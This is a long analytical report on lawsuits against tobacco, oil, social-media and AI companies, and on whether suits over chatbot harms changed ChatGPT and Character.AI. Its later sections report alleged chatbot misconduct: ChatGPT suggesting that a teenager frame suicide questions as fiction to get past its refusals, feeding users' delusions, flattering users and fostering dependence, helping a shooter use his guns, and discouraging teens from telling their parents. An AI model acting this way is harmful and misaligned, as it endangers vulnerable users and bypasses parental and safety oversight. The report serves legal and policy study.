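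The weak point in Boulder's position is that misleading advertising doesn't cause a wildfire by itself. Boulder has to argue that deception led people to burn more fuel, which brings emissions back into the case. The companies' position is awkward too, because they are asking the court to block state suits in favour of a federal system that no longer covers these emissions. The EPA recently revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, and now says it has no authority to regulate them under the Clean Air Act.

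The court may not answer either question yet. It can normally review a state court's decision only after a final judgment, and Boulder's case is still at an early stage. When the justices took the case, they told both sides to address whether the court had the power to hear it, SCOTUSblog reported. Both liberal and conservative justices raised the point again in October. The companies' lawyer conceded that their only injury so far was the cost of defending themselves, but said that dozens of suits for billions of dollars made an answer urgent.

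Justice Alito is not taking part, so the court could split four to four. A tie would leave the Colorado ruling in place, and the case would continue in state court. The case would also continue there if the justices decided that the appeal came too soon. A ruling for the companies could end many of the suits, but it might not end those that rely most on claims of deception.

### Investors' reaction

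Sato, Gostlow and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of climate litigation on firm value*, studied 108 climate suits against companies listed in the United States and Europe, covering 2005 to 2021. They compared each company's return around a filing or judgment with the return expected from the share's usual behaviour. This removes the effect of general market movements, but not of other company news on the same days.

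Returns were on average 0.41% lower than expected after a filing or an unfavourable judgment. For the "Carbon Majors", mainly the largest fossil-fuel producers, the shortfall was 0.57% after a filing and 1.50% after an unfavourable judgment. Suits that used a new legal argument or were brought in a new jurisdiction had larger effects. Investors therefore seem to react partly to what a case could mean for later ones.

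A fall of 1.5% would take $3 billion off the value of a company worth $200 billion, which is a lot when no large emitter has had to pay climate damages. But oil company shares often move that much on an ordinary day, and the study doesn't show whether managers did anything differently afterwards. The effect also seems to depend on the company and the period. In their 2023 working paper, Sato and colleagues found no significant effect from filings against other kinds of company. The research also found no significant effect before 2019, according to *Impacts of climate litigation on firm value*, a summary by the law firm Anderson Strathern.

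### What companies have changed

The clearest changes are in advertising. In October 2025 a Paris court found that TotalEnergies had misled consumers about its progress towards carbon neutrality while it expanded oil and gas production. Setzer and Higham describe this as the first court ruling to hold a major multinational oil company liable for misleading environmental claims. EnergyAustralia apologised to customers over its "Go Neutral" scheme to settle a suit before trial. In 2024 an Amsterdam court found that 15 of 19 environmental claims by the airline KLM were misleading or otherwise unlawful, but did not order KLM to withdraw them because it had already stopped using them.

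A company can obey such a ruling without reducing its emissions, and the easiest way is often to say nothing. When a Brazilian consumer group demanded information about the carbon offsets that the airline Gol sold to passengers, Gol ended the programme and deleted its publicity. The group sued anyway. Setzer and Higham call this kind of retreat "greenhushing". It stops a company from misleading customers, but it can also leave outsiders with less information about what the company is doing.

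New suits over misleading claims are becoming less common. Companies may have learned to make only claims they can support, which would be a success for the litigation. But campaigners may also be holding back because they don't want to discourage companies from talking about the climate at all. Setzer and Higham say nobody has yet worked out which explanation is right.

Evidence on investment is thinner, and the best comes from suits against public authorities that approve projects. In *Finch v. Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court ruled that the council should have considered the emissions from burning the oil that new wells would produce before it approved them. Drilling at the site stopped, and two years later the developer had not submitted the new environmental assessment it had promised. The ruling also contributed to the end of a planned coal mine in Cumbria. In Brazil,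 similar suits have not stopped the state oil company from drilling near the mouth of the Amazon.

These projects are small compared with Shell's worldwide business, and *Finch* only requires an authority to consider the emissions; it can still approve the project. But the ruling affected drilling more visibly than the order against Shell did, because the developer in Surrey needed a permit and could not carry on while it argued about the law.

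### Why suits against governments did better

The best-known climate suit against a government is *Urgenda*, named after the Dutch environmental group that brought it. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch state to cut national emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in 2019. The government closed a coal power station years early, partly to comply. Emissions in 2020 were just over 25% below the 1990 level, but the state would probably have missed the target without the pandemic and a mild winter.

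Human-rights treaties and constitutions bind governments directly, which gave Urgenda a firmer legal basis than Milieudefensie had. The European Convention on Human Rights protects life and home, and the Dutch Supreme Court held that the state must do its part against climate change because it endangers both. Private companies are not parties to the convention, so a claimant suing one has to invoke those rights indirectly, through a general duty of care.

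In Urgenda, the Dutch state also accepted the scientific basis for developed countries to cut emissions by 25% to 40%, and had itself aimed for 30% until 2011. The court required it to meet the bottom of that range. The judges in the Shell case had no equivalent figure for an oil company.

Judges are also more comfortable telling a government to meet a target, because ministers and parliament can still choose how. Setting a limit for one company looks more like writing a law. In March 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to stop BMW and Mercedes from selling new petrol and diesel cars after 2030, because it held that carbon budgets for individual companies were a matter for the legislature. A government can also bind every company in its territory, so a competitor there can't simply take the business another gives up.

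Claimants still have a mixed record against governments, having lost 31 of the 49 national-policy cases that reached a country's highest court. The comparison with companies rests on very few decisions, since judges have ruled on the facts in only two cases of this kind, Lliuya's and the first Shell case.

Winning a climate case doesn't guarantee that the government will comply. In 2024 South Korea's Constitutional Court gave the legislature until February 2026 to set emissions targets for 2031 to 2049, but the legislature missed the deadline. A lawyer for the young claimants still believes the ruling led the government to adopt a stronger target for 2035. In New York a judge ordered the state's environmental agency to issue overdue regulations required by a 2019 climate law. The agency appealed, which suspended the order, and the governor began lobbying to weaken the law.

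Victories against governments help later suits against companies, including in other countries. Setzer and Higham found that claimants cited national-policy cases in more than 70% of the 25 suits seeking to change a company's whole business. The Dutch appeal judges drew on *Urgenda* when they recognised Shell's duty, as Taylor Wessing's *Will the judgment of the Court of Appeal mark a pivotal shift* (2024) explains. They also drew on a 2024 European Court of Human Rights ruling against Switzerland. In December 2025 a Swiss court relied on the same ruling when it let four Indonesian islanders sue the cement maker Holcim for damages and a 43% cut in its emissions by 2030.

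## How closely do the AI cases resemble tobacco and climate?

Families suing over a chatbot have more in common with smokers than with climate campaigners, because they can name a victim, a product and a company. Suits that try to stop a future model are closer to the climate cases, because the worst harm they describe has not happened. The social-media trials of 2026 are a closer comparison than tobacco or climate, because they also concerned software's effects on young people's mental health, and Meta, the main defendant, is a frontier developer.

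| Feature | Tobacco | Climate | Social media | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | Sick smokers; states with medical bills | Nearly everyone, but few losses traceable to one company | Young users and their families | Users, families, authors; none yet for a future catastrophe |
| Proof of causation | Strong statistics, but smokers chose to smoke | Many emitters contribute to every harm | Disputed, though one jury accepted it | Chat logs help; other causes remain |
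| Internal documents | Decades of concealment | Oil companies' early knowledge of warming | Staff warnings at Meta | Few public so far, but many open warnings |
| Defendants | Four large American manufacturers | Producers in many countries | A handful, mostly American | Five large American developers, with rivals abroad |
| Safer design | No safe cigarette | Other sources of energy | Time limits, fewer notifications | Available for many chatbot harms; uncertain for the most capable models |
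| Passing on costs | Easy, because the large firms raised prices together | Hard for one company, since oil sells at a world price | Hard, because most users pay nothing | Possible with subscribers, but rivals may undercut |
| First suit to changed conduct | 45 years; five from the first state's suit | Adverts changed; no order to cut emissions is in force | About three years from the states' 2023 suit | Too early to say |

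### The social-media verdicts of 2026

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who had used YouTube from the age of six and Instagram from nine. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%, although YouTube's records showed that Kaley had spent about a minute a day on its endless feed of short videos. Meta blamed her turbulent home life, but she only had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, not the sole cause (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*).

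Lawyers had long thought such cases hopeless because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers avoided it by suing over design, including infinite feeds, autoplay and notifications. The judge told jurors to ignore the content of the posts and videos. In June she refused to overturn the verdict, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content found on the platform", according to *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, by the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner. She rejected the companies' free-speech defence for the same reason.

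Meta and YouTube both appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). They have a reasonable argument, because the design is hard to separate from the content. An endless feed of dull videos would probably not addict anyone. A second trial in Los Angeles would have shown whether another jury agreed with the first. The plaintiff dropped that case days before the trial began, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled and left Meta as the only defendant (Constantin, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, 2026).

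New Mexico's suit led to the first order to change the platforms. After the jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for misleading the public about safety, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in August that the company had also created a public nuisance. He compared the harm to pollution from a factory. KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports that the $567 million will go to a fund for teenagers' mental health and that the judge's conduct order will last five years. The order also requires Meta to prevent children in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised conversations with its chatbots. So a state judge has already used public nuisance, which Florida also alleges against OpenAI, to restrict a frontier developer's AI product.

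The order is narrow. It limits under-18s to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. It applies only in New Mexico and has no deadline, according to *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026), and Meta has said it will appeal. *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that investors "seemed to shrug off" the combined $942 million. The sum was less than 2% of Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion.

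Meta agreed to broader changes later that month. It had tried to appeal on Section 230 grounds before the states' federal trial, but on 10 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court refused to hear the case. The court reasoned that the law can be a defence to liability but doesn't make a company immune from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. Meta therefore had to go to trial before appealing, and it settled in the second week. The terms include a default limit of two hours a day for under-18s and a block on use between midnight and 6am, and only a parent can lift either one, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). An independent auditor will check compliance, and Meta may not make deceptive claims about its safety features.

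Under its settlement with the states, Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if other large platforms adopt comparable protections (Washington Examiner, *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*, 2026). Meta's own figure of $18 billion apparently includes a separate award for Texas (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Spread over ten years, the full $17.1 billion is less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue per year. The judge approved the settlement on the day the states announced it (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

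The largest sum came from a separate New Mexico case about privacy and other promises to Facebook users. In October Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years. The jury had counted nearly 44 million violations, about 20 per state resident. The legal maximum of $5,000 each would have brought the penalty to $219.5 billion. According to Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, Meta argued that the state never showed that any New Mexican saw, relied on or was harmed by the statements. Meta has signalled that it will appeal, which could take three or four years. The judge has not yet decided whether to order changes in the company's conduct.

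### What carries over to chatbots

Section 230 protects a chatbot's developer less than it protects Instagram, because the developer's own model generates the text. A developer could argue that the text comes from other people's writing in the training data, but the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner considers that argument hard to sustain when the model produces new text in answer to a user. OpenAI's Sam Altman seemed to distance the industry from the Section 230 defence when a senator asked about it in 2023. The defence has not been central to the suits against AI companies so far.

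The free-speech defence may be stronger in chatbot cases, however. Kaley's lawyers could challenge autoplay without mentioning any video, but a family suing over a suicide will usually want to show the jury what the chatbot said, which brings the case closer to a claim about speech. Courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as speech. Plaintiffs can reduce the risk that the defence succeeds by concentrating on missing age checks or on a chatbot's failure to end a dangerous conversation. These claims resemble the design claims that worked in Los Angeles.

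Chatbot plaintiffs also have better evidence than smokers or flood victims had. A chat log can show what a user asked, what the model answered and how long the conversation lasted. It can't show whether a person who was already ill would have died anyway, but under the "substantial factor" test plaintiffs don't have to prove that the chatbot was the only cause. Authors have an even stronger case when they can show that a company copied a particular book. People worried about a catastrophe have no such record, and they face the difficulty that defeated the Peruvian farmer's claim, because the harm they fear, like the flooding of his house, has not yet happened.

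States can avoid much of this difficulty with consumer-protection claims. In the $25 billion case, New Mexico won by proving what Meta had said and what its employees knew, without tracing an injury to each statement. The result is encouraging for the attorneys general suing OpenAI, though an appeals court may still find the penalty excessive.

A safer design is also easier to describe for a chatbot than for a cigarette. In many American states, a plaintiff who claims a product's design is defective must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. A chatbot can refuse to discuss methods of suicide and still help with homework, and if one company's model does this, plaintiffs suing another company can cite it as the alternative. But a plaintiff who argues that a very capable model is too dangerous to build has no safer version to show the court.

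### One defendant or the whole industry

Bloomberg Law's *Meta Suits Could Reshape Industry, Not Just Profits* (2026) points out that most social-media companies, unlike the tobacco companies, have no price to raise. A large penalty therefore comes out of their profits unless they can earn more from advertising. Frontier developers charge subscribers and businesses but also have many users who pay nothing. If only one developer has to pay damages, it will struggle to raise prices without losing customers.

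Competition also limits court orders about conduct. Judge Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations, the features critics most wanted him to restrict, because Meta's rivals use them too and restricting only Meta would have hurt the company. The states dealt with this problem by bargaining. If rivals accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit for teenagers falls from two hours to one, and the states receive the extra money.

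OpenAI could make the same objection in the nine states' cases, since customers could switch to Google or Anthropic if a judge restricted only ChatGPT. The nonprofits avoid part of this problem by suing five developers at once, but those developers could still object that customers could switch to developers abroad.

### When the defendant has already warned everyone

In December 1953, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI executives have done almost the opposite. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a public letter about the risk of human extinction from AI. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that such warnings draw politicians' attention away from present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. The evidence that executives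 intend this is circumstantial, and they may be sincere, but plaintiffs can use their statements in either case.

In a negligence case, the warnings help show that a danger was foreseeable. American courts generally let a plaintiff use a company's own statements as evidence against it. A developer that has said its models could carry out cyberattacks will struggle to claim that nobody could have predicted one. Releasing the model anyway, without reasonable safeguards, could also support punitive damages. But a remark about human extinction doesn't show that the company foresaw a teenager's suicide. An internal test or an employee's warning about that specific risk would help the family much more, so discovery remains as important as it was in the tobacco cases.

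The warnings make deception harder to prove. A developer can say that it hid nothing, and may add that adult users accepted a risk they had heard about. Cigarette makers made similar arguments based on the warning labels on their packs. The argument about accepted risk doesn't work against someone shot by a ChatGPT user, because the victim never accepted any risk, and it would be awkward to use against a child.

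General warnings also don't cancel specific assurances. Florida alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for children, according to The Next Web. Facebook had promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but it notified them of only two apps among thousands, and this counted against Meta in the $25 billion ruling. Frontier developers publish promises about how they will test models before release, and a state may find it easier to prove that a company broke one than that its next model is dangerous.

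On balance, the warnings probably help plaintiffs, especially in negligence cases. But if they start to cost developers money, company lawyers will advise executives to say less, much as some companies stopped talking about their climate plans after greenwashing suits.

### A product that changes within months

A cigarette sold in 2026 is nearly identical to one sold in 1995, as Bloomberg Law notes, so a cigarette maker that lost a case after ten years was still selling much the same product. The chatbot suits filed in November 2025 concerned GPT-4o, but OpenAI released several newer models while the families waited for a trial.

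Replacing a model has little effect on a claim for damages, but it could make an injunction about that model useless by the time a judge signs it. Plaintiffs therefore need orders about practices that continue from one model to the next, such as age checks, testing before release and responses to users who mention suicide. The New Mexico order and the states' settlement with Meta both take this approach. Plaintiffs also need the developer to preserve the old model so their experts can test how it behaved.

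Because their products change rapidly, developers can argue in their defence that they have already fixed the problem. American federal courts don't automatically accept this, since a company could resume its old conduct once the case ended. But a judge may see less need for an order, as happened when the airline KLM had already withdrawn its misleading adverts. The law also gives companies some encouragement to fix problems, because plaintiffs generally can't use a later fix to prove earlier carelessness. They may still be able to use it to show that a safer design was feasible.

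The speed at which AI products change does help plaintiffs in one way. Tobacco companies could never make cigarettes safe, but a developer with a reason to change how a chatbot responds can do so in weeks. An early settlement could therefore have an effect that an excellent judgment five years later would not.

### Is this AI's "Big Tobacco moment"?

The phrase "Big Tobacco moment" spread after Florida sued OpenAI. Politico's *The lawsuits that could give AI its 'Big Tobacco' moment* (Mak, 2026) described the suit as the boldest example of a strategy that had moved from tobacco to social media and then to AI. The Next Web draws the comparison because the tobacco companies lost for hiding risks they knew about, and Florida accuses OpenAI of something similar. The comparison will be much stronger if discovery produces documents showing that OpenAI did this. So far, the most damaging public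 records have come from Meta's social-media business.

Some supporters expect too much because they overrate the effect of the tobacco litigation. In *New Addiction Lawsuits May Be Best Bet to Tame Big AI*, the psychiatrist Frances credits the 1990s litigation and accompanying regulation with "cutting Big Tobacco down to size", and cites a fall in adult smoking from 43% to 12%. But most of that decline came before the 1998 settlement, when the rate was already down to about 24%.

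Bloomberg Law's *Why Social Media Litigation Will Change the Game* (2026) argues that the tobacco suits mattered most because they changed the culture and made cigarette makers outcasts. That would be harder to repeat with AI. Smokers who quit lost little of practical value, but many people, possibly including jurors, use chatbots for work or study and would resist losing them. A plaintiff who asks for a safer chatbot will probably get more sympathy than one who wants to stop the technology.

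Michelle Lopes Maldonado of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose funders include Anthropic and Alphabet, told Politico that the suits reflect frustration at the lack of a uniform federal standard. Congress refused to shield the tobacco companies from lawsuits. But AI developers are asking for federal rules while the first cases are still at an early stage, so Congress could change the law before plaintiffs have put nearly as much pressure on developers as the states put on the tobacco companies.

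## Have the suits over chatbot harms changed the products?

Character.AI and OpenAI have both changed their chatbots considerably since families began suing them. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its bots. OpenAI added parental controls, began estimating its users' ages and released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. No court ordered these changes. The lawsuits probably explain the timing of several, but regulators, legislators and journalists were also pressing for them. Nobody has yet shown that the changes have made teenagers safer.

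### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app, where he talked to a bot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had hired them and licensed the company's technology.

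In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy, so Conway did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the death. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, she treated the app as a product where the alleged defect was in its design, not in the ideas its bots expressed. The product-liability claims against Google and the founders also survived, according to the technology site Futurism, but Conway dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally caused emotional distress.

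Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protected what its bots said. MarketBeat reported that Judge Conway was "not prepared" to hold that their output was speech "at this stage". She did let the company rely on its users' own right to receive that output, which left it with a narrower free-speech defence. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, criticises her analysis as cursory and notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately.

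No appeal court reviewed Judge Conway's ruling that Garcia's suit against Character.AI could proceed, so other judges are free to disagree with it. In January 2026 Garcia and several other families settled with Character.AI and Google on private terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies promised anything about their products. The law professor Eric Goldman predicted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the ruling would encourage more suits, but he warned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

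### What the plaintiffs want from OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide to him 1,275 times and that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, Fortune (2025) reported. They also say that OpenAI already had the technology to end a conversation, because it blocked requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If they prove both points, a jury would have evidence that OpenAI could detect the danger and had a safer design available.

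The Raines want damages and a detailed set of changes, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide* and the Los Angeles Times (2025). The table compares their requests with what OpenAI has done since, based on OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) and Fortune's article on the launch (2026).

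| The Raines' request | What OpenAI has done |
|---|---|
| Verify every user's age | Estimates ages, and lets adults it has mistaken for teenagers prove their age |
| Parental consent and controls for minors | Offers controls, which work only if parent and teenager both opt in |
| End conversations about methods of suicide or self-harm | Applies stricter safeguards to teenagers and alerts linked parents in some high-risk situations |
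| Quarterly audits by an independent monitor | Publishes its own tests of how its models treat under-18s |

OpenAI has moved some way towards the features the Raines asked for, but it still decides for itself whether they work well enough. Meta accepted an independent auditor only when it settled with the states mid-trial.

Most later private suits ask for less specific changes. Jacob Irwin of Wisconsin and Allan Brooks of Ontario say ChatGPT fed their delusions. Their complaints, published by the nonprofit Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which helps represent them, each seek damages and an order for "reasonable safeguards". Michael Lines makes a similar request in Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). An anonymous plaintiff who says ChatGPT deepened a stalker's delusions wants a court to stop the chatbot from providing therapy at all, according to Bloomberg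 Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

The suits over the Florida State University shooting concern people who never used the chatbot. A gunman killed two people there in April 2025 and wounded several others. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI and the accused student, Phoenix Ikner, in May 2026. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), she alleges that ChatGPT identified Ikner's guns from photographs and explained how to use them. She says OpenAI should have sent such conversations to a human reviewer, but her complaint asks only for money. Reese Gourley, a survivor, filed a federal suit in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

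The eight attorneys general who sued in October 2026 want money and changes to ChatGPT, and some want limits on self-improving models. They accuse OpenAI of designing the chatbot to win users' trust and of misleading the public about its safety. Arizona's attorney general also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, according to Fortune.

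### Duty and free speech

OpenAI has asked a judge to dismiss Joshi's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). American law doesn't usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. California's Supreme Court made an exception in *Tarasoff* (1976) for therapists whose patients threaten an identifiable person, but a Florida appeal court declined to follow it in 1991.

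Joshi responds in her complaint that anyone who read all of Ikner's conversations would have realised that he was planning an attack. But OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users, and no person was reading the conversations. Her better argument is that OpenAI's product gave Ikner practical help, so the company did more than fail to warn. Florida law can impose a duty on a business whose own conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others. The judge would still have to decide whether a chatbot that answers questions about guns creates that kind of risk.

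OpenAI also says that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources, as Jeff Martin of the Associated Press reported. That claim supports both its free-speech defence and its argument about causation. Joshi answers that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The defence is stronger here than it was in Garcia's case, because much of Joshi's complaint is about the information itself. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a federal appeals court let relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for hired killers, but that publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals, and OpenAI has made no such concession.

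The duty defence is less useful against the Raines because Adam was OpenAI's own user and, his family say, the company's systems had detected that he was in danger.

### The order of events

The timeline sets the main product changes beside the suits and the other pressures on the two companies.

| Date | Lawsuits | Other pressure | Product changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Press coverage of her son's death | Character.AI adds helpline pop-ups and tighter limits on content for minors |
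| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Texas opens an inquiry | Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers |
| May 2025 | Conway lets Garcia's suit go ahead | | |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children | OpenAI promises parental controls |
| September 2025 | More families sue Character.AI | Federal Trade Commission inquiry; Senate hearing | OpenAI announces age prediction and launches parental controls |
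| October 2025 | | California passes a law on companion chatbots | OpenAI improves crisis responses; Character.AI announces its ban on open-ended chat for under-18s |
| November 2025 | Seven new suits against OpenAI | | Character.AI's ban takes effect |
| January 2026 | Garcia and other families settle | California's law takes effect | OpenAI introduces age prediction |
| February 2026 | | Canadian ministers question OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
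| May–July 2026 | Joshi and Florida sue OpenAI | Other states serve a subpoena | OpenAI adds alerts to parents about violent threats |
| August 2026 | Gourley sues OpenAI | Meta settles with the states | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI | A watchdog rates ChatGPT unsafe for under-18s | |

With this many events, almost any product change would fall close to a lawsuit, so timing alone is weak evidence that a suit caused a change. Still, no major change came soon after Conway's ruling, the main court victory in the table. The companies acted around the time of new suits, hearings and inquiries, when the public was paying attention. Their own explanations and the details of each change are better evidence of what caused it.

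### How much the suits explain

Character.AI's first changes have the clearest link to a lawsuit. The company announced them on the day Garcia sued, before any regulator had announced an inquiry. It introduced its model for teenagers three days after the Texas suit, but said it had been developing the model over the previous month. The Texas suit therefore can't have started that work, though Garcia's could have.

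The later ban on open-ended chat was a much bigger step, because people mainly use Character.AI for such conversations. The company attributed the ban to news reports and questions from regulators. It didn't mention the lawsuits, but a company defending itself in court has good reason not to. The day before the announcement, senators had also proposed a national ban on companion chatbots for minors. But Garcia had testified at the Senate hearing in September, and the families' complaints had supplied many of the examples that journalists and politicians used, so the suits were probably an indirect cause. The January settlement can't explain the ban, which was already in force, although the company may have expected the ban to help in negotiations.

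Character.AI also gave up less than the ban might suggest, since it said that under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users. The company was far smaller than OpenAI and announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, so its decision is a poor guide to what a richer developer would give up.

OpenAI announced plans for parental controls on the day the Raines sued. It said in a blog post that recent "heartbreaking cases" had led it to share more about its work. A week later it promised to let parents link their accounts to their teenagers' within a month and receive an alert if a teenager seemed to be in acute distress, according to Dexerto's *OpenAI adds new parental controls for ChatGPT teen users*. It also said this work was already under way. The controls launched five weeks after the suit. A company can't design such a system in a day, so the suit probably made OpenAI announce and finish the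 controls sooner but may not have given it the idea.

OpenAI announced age prediction on 16 September 2025, the day Matthew Raine and Garcia testified in the Senate and five days after the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, opened its inquiry. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Unveils Teen-Specific ChatGPT With Age Checks and Crisis Protocols*, ChatGPT would also refuse to discuss self-harm with teenagers, even in creative writing. This rule points to the Raines' case in particular, because the Raines had alleged that Adam got past the chatbot's refusals by saying he was writing a story, and that ChatGPT itself had suggested this. A general demand for child safety would not have produced such a specific rule, but OpenAI could have learned of the loophole as easily from press coverage as from the complaint.

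The suits account for less of the change in how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis. Nearly three weeks before the Raines sued, OpenAI released GPT-5, which it said was less prone to flatter users or encourage emotional dependence. After they sued, OpenAI acknowledged to CBS News that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it then worked on that problem. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o, the model in most of the early suits, but it said only about 0.1% of users still chose that model each day, so commercial reasons alone could explain the decision.

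After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI also promised Canada's government that it would refer dangerous users to the police more readily. In July 2026 it began to notify parents when a teenager broke its rules on violent threats, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. By then it faced both suits over two shootings and pressure from governments, and no public evidence shows how much each contributed to the changes.

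ChatGPT for Teens is the hardest change to explain. OpenAI presented it as a product for learning and did not mention the lawsuits. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, by theinnovationattorney, reports that Florida had sued OpenAI on 1 June and that other states had served it with a subpoena on 12 June. Meta was also on trial at the time over young people's use of its apps. This legal pressure gave OpenAI a reason to act, but so did schools' complaints about cheating and the chance to win over parents.

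The suits also had an effect through legislation, which would remain in force even if every current plaintiff settled. Garcia campaigned for California's companion-chatbot law, which requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and lets people sue over violations.

### Where the changes apply

The changes have spread well beyond the places where people sued. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens worldwide, although MacRumors reported that full availability in Australia would come three weeks later. Age prediction also began in most countries at once, but local rules delayed it in the European Union. Character.AI's ban applied beyond the American states where families had sued. Teenagers in Britain or Brazil therefore get protections that American plaintiffs helped to bring about. The New Mexico order on Meta's chatbots, by contrast, protects only children in that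 state.

OpenAI had little to gain from limiting these features to the United States. Once it had built them, offering them elsewhere added little expense, and withholding them would have been hard to defend after a death. It also faces suits in California from people who live abroad, including Brooks. This reasoning applies to safety settings that barely reduce revenue or usefulness, but it would not necessarily lead a developer to delay its best model everywhere over one court's objection.

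Voluntary changes are also easier to reverse than court-ordered ones, which a company must ask the judge to relax. In October 2025, seven weeks after the Raines sued, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution over mental health and would now relax the limits for most adults.

### Do the safeguards work?

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that the updated GPT-5 gave an acceptable answer 91% of the time in difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI designed and scored the tests itself. It also estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, about 1.2 million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Multiplying that number by the 9% failure rate would not give a count of bad answers, because OpenAI chose unusually hard conversations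 for the tests.

For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), researchers at Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, tested ChatGPT before and after the launch of its teen version. They ran more than 4,000 prompts, repeating the same ones on the same kinds of account. They found that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, as promised. But after the launch it failed to refer users to help in more than a quarter of the cases where the researchers thought it should, and some protections had become worse.

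Parental alerts did badly too. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. Age prediction never switched accounts registered to adults to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have taken place before parental controls had finished activating, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Such a delay might explain the missing alerts, but it would not explain the missed referrals, since ChatGPT is supposed to offer those whether or not a parent has linked an account. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI, which makes its harsh verdict somewhat more credible.

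Neither set of tests measures what happened to real teenagers. OpenAI introduced the teen version gradually, so it could learn more by comparing accounts that received it early with similar ones that received it late. It could check, for example, whether the early group returned less often to conversations about self-harm. Outsiders don't have the data, and even OpenAI can't see what most users do after they close the app.

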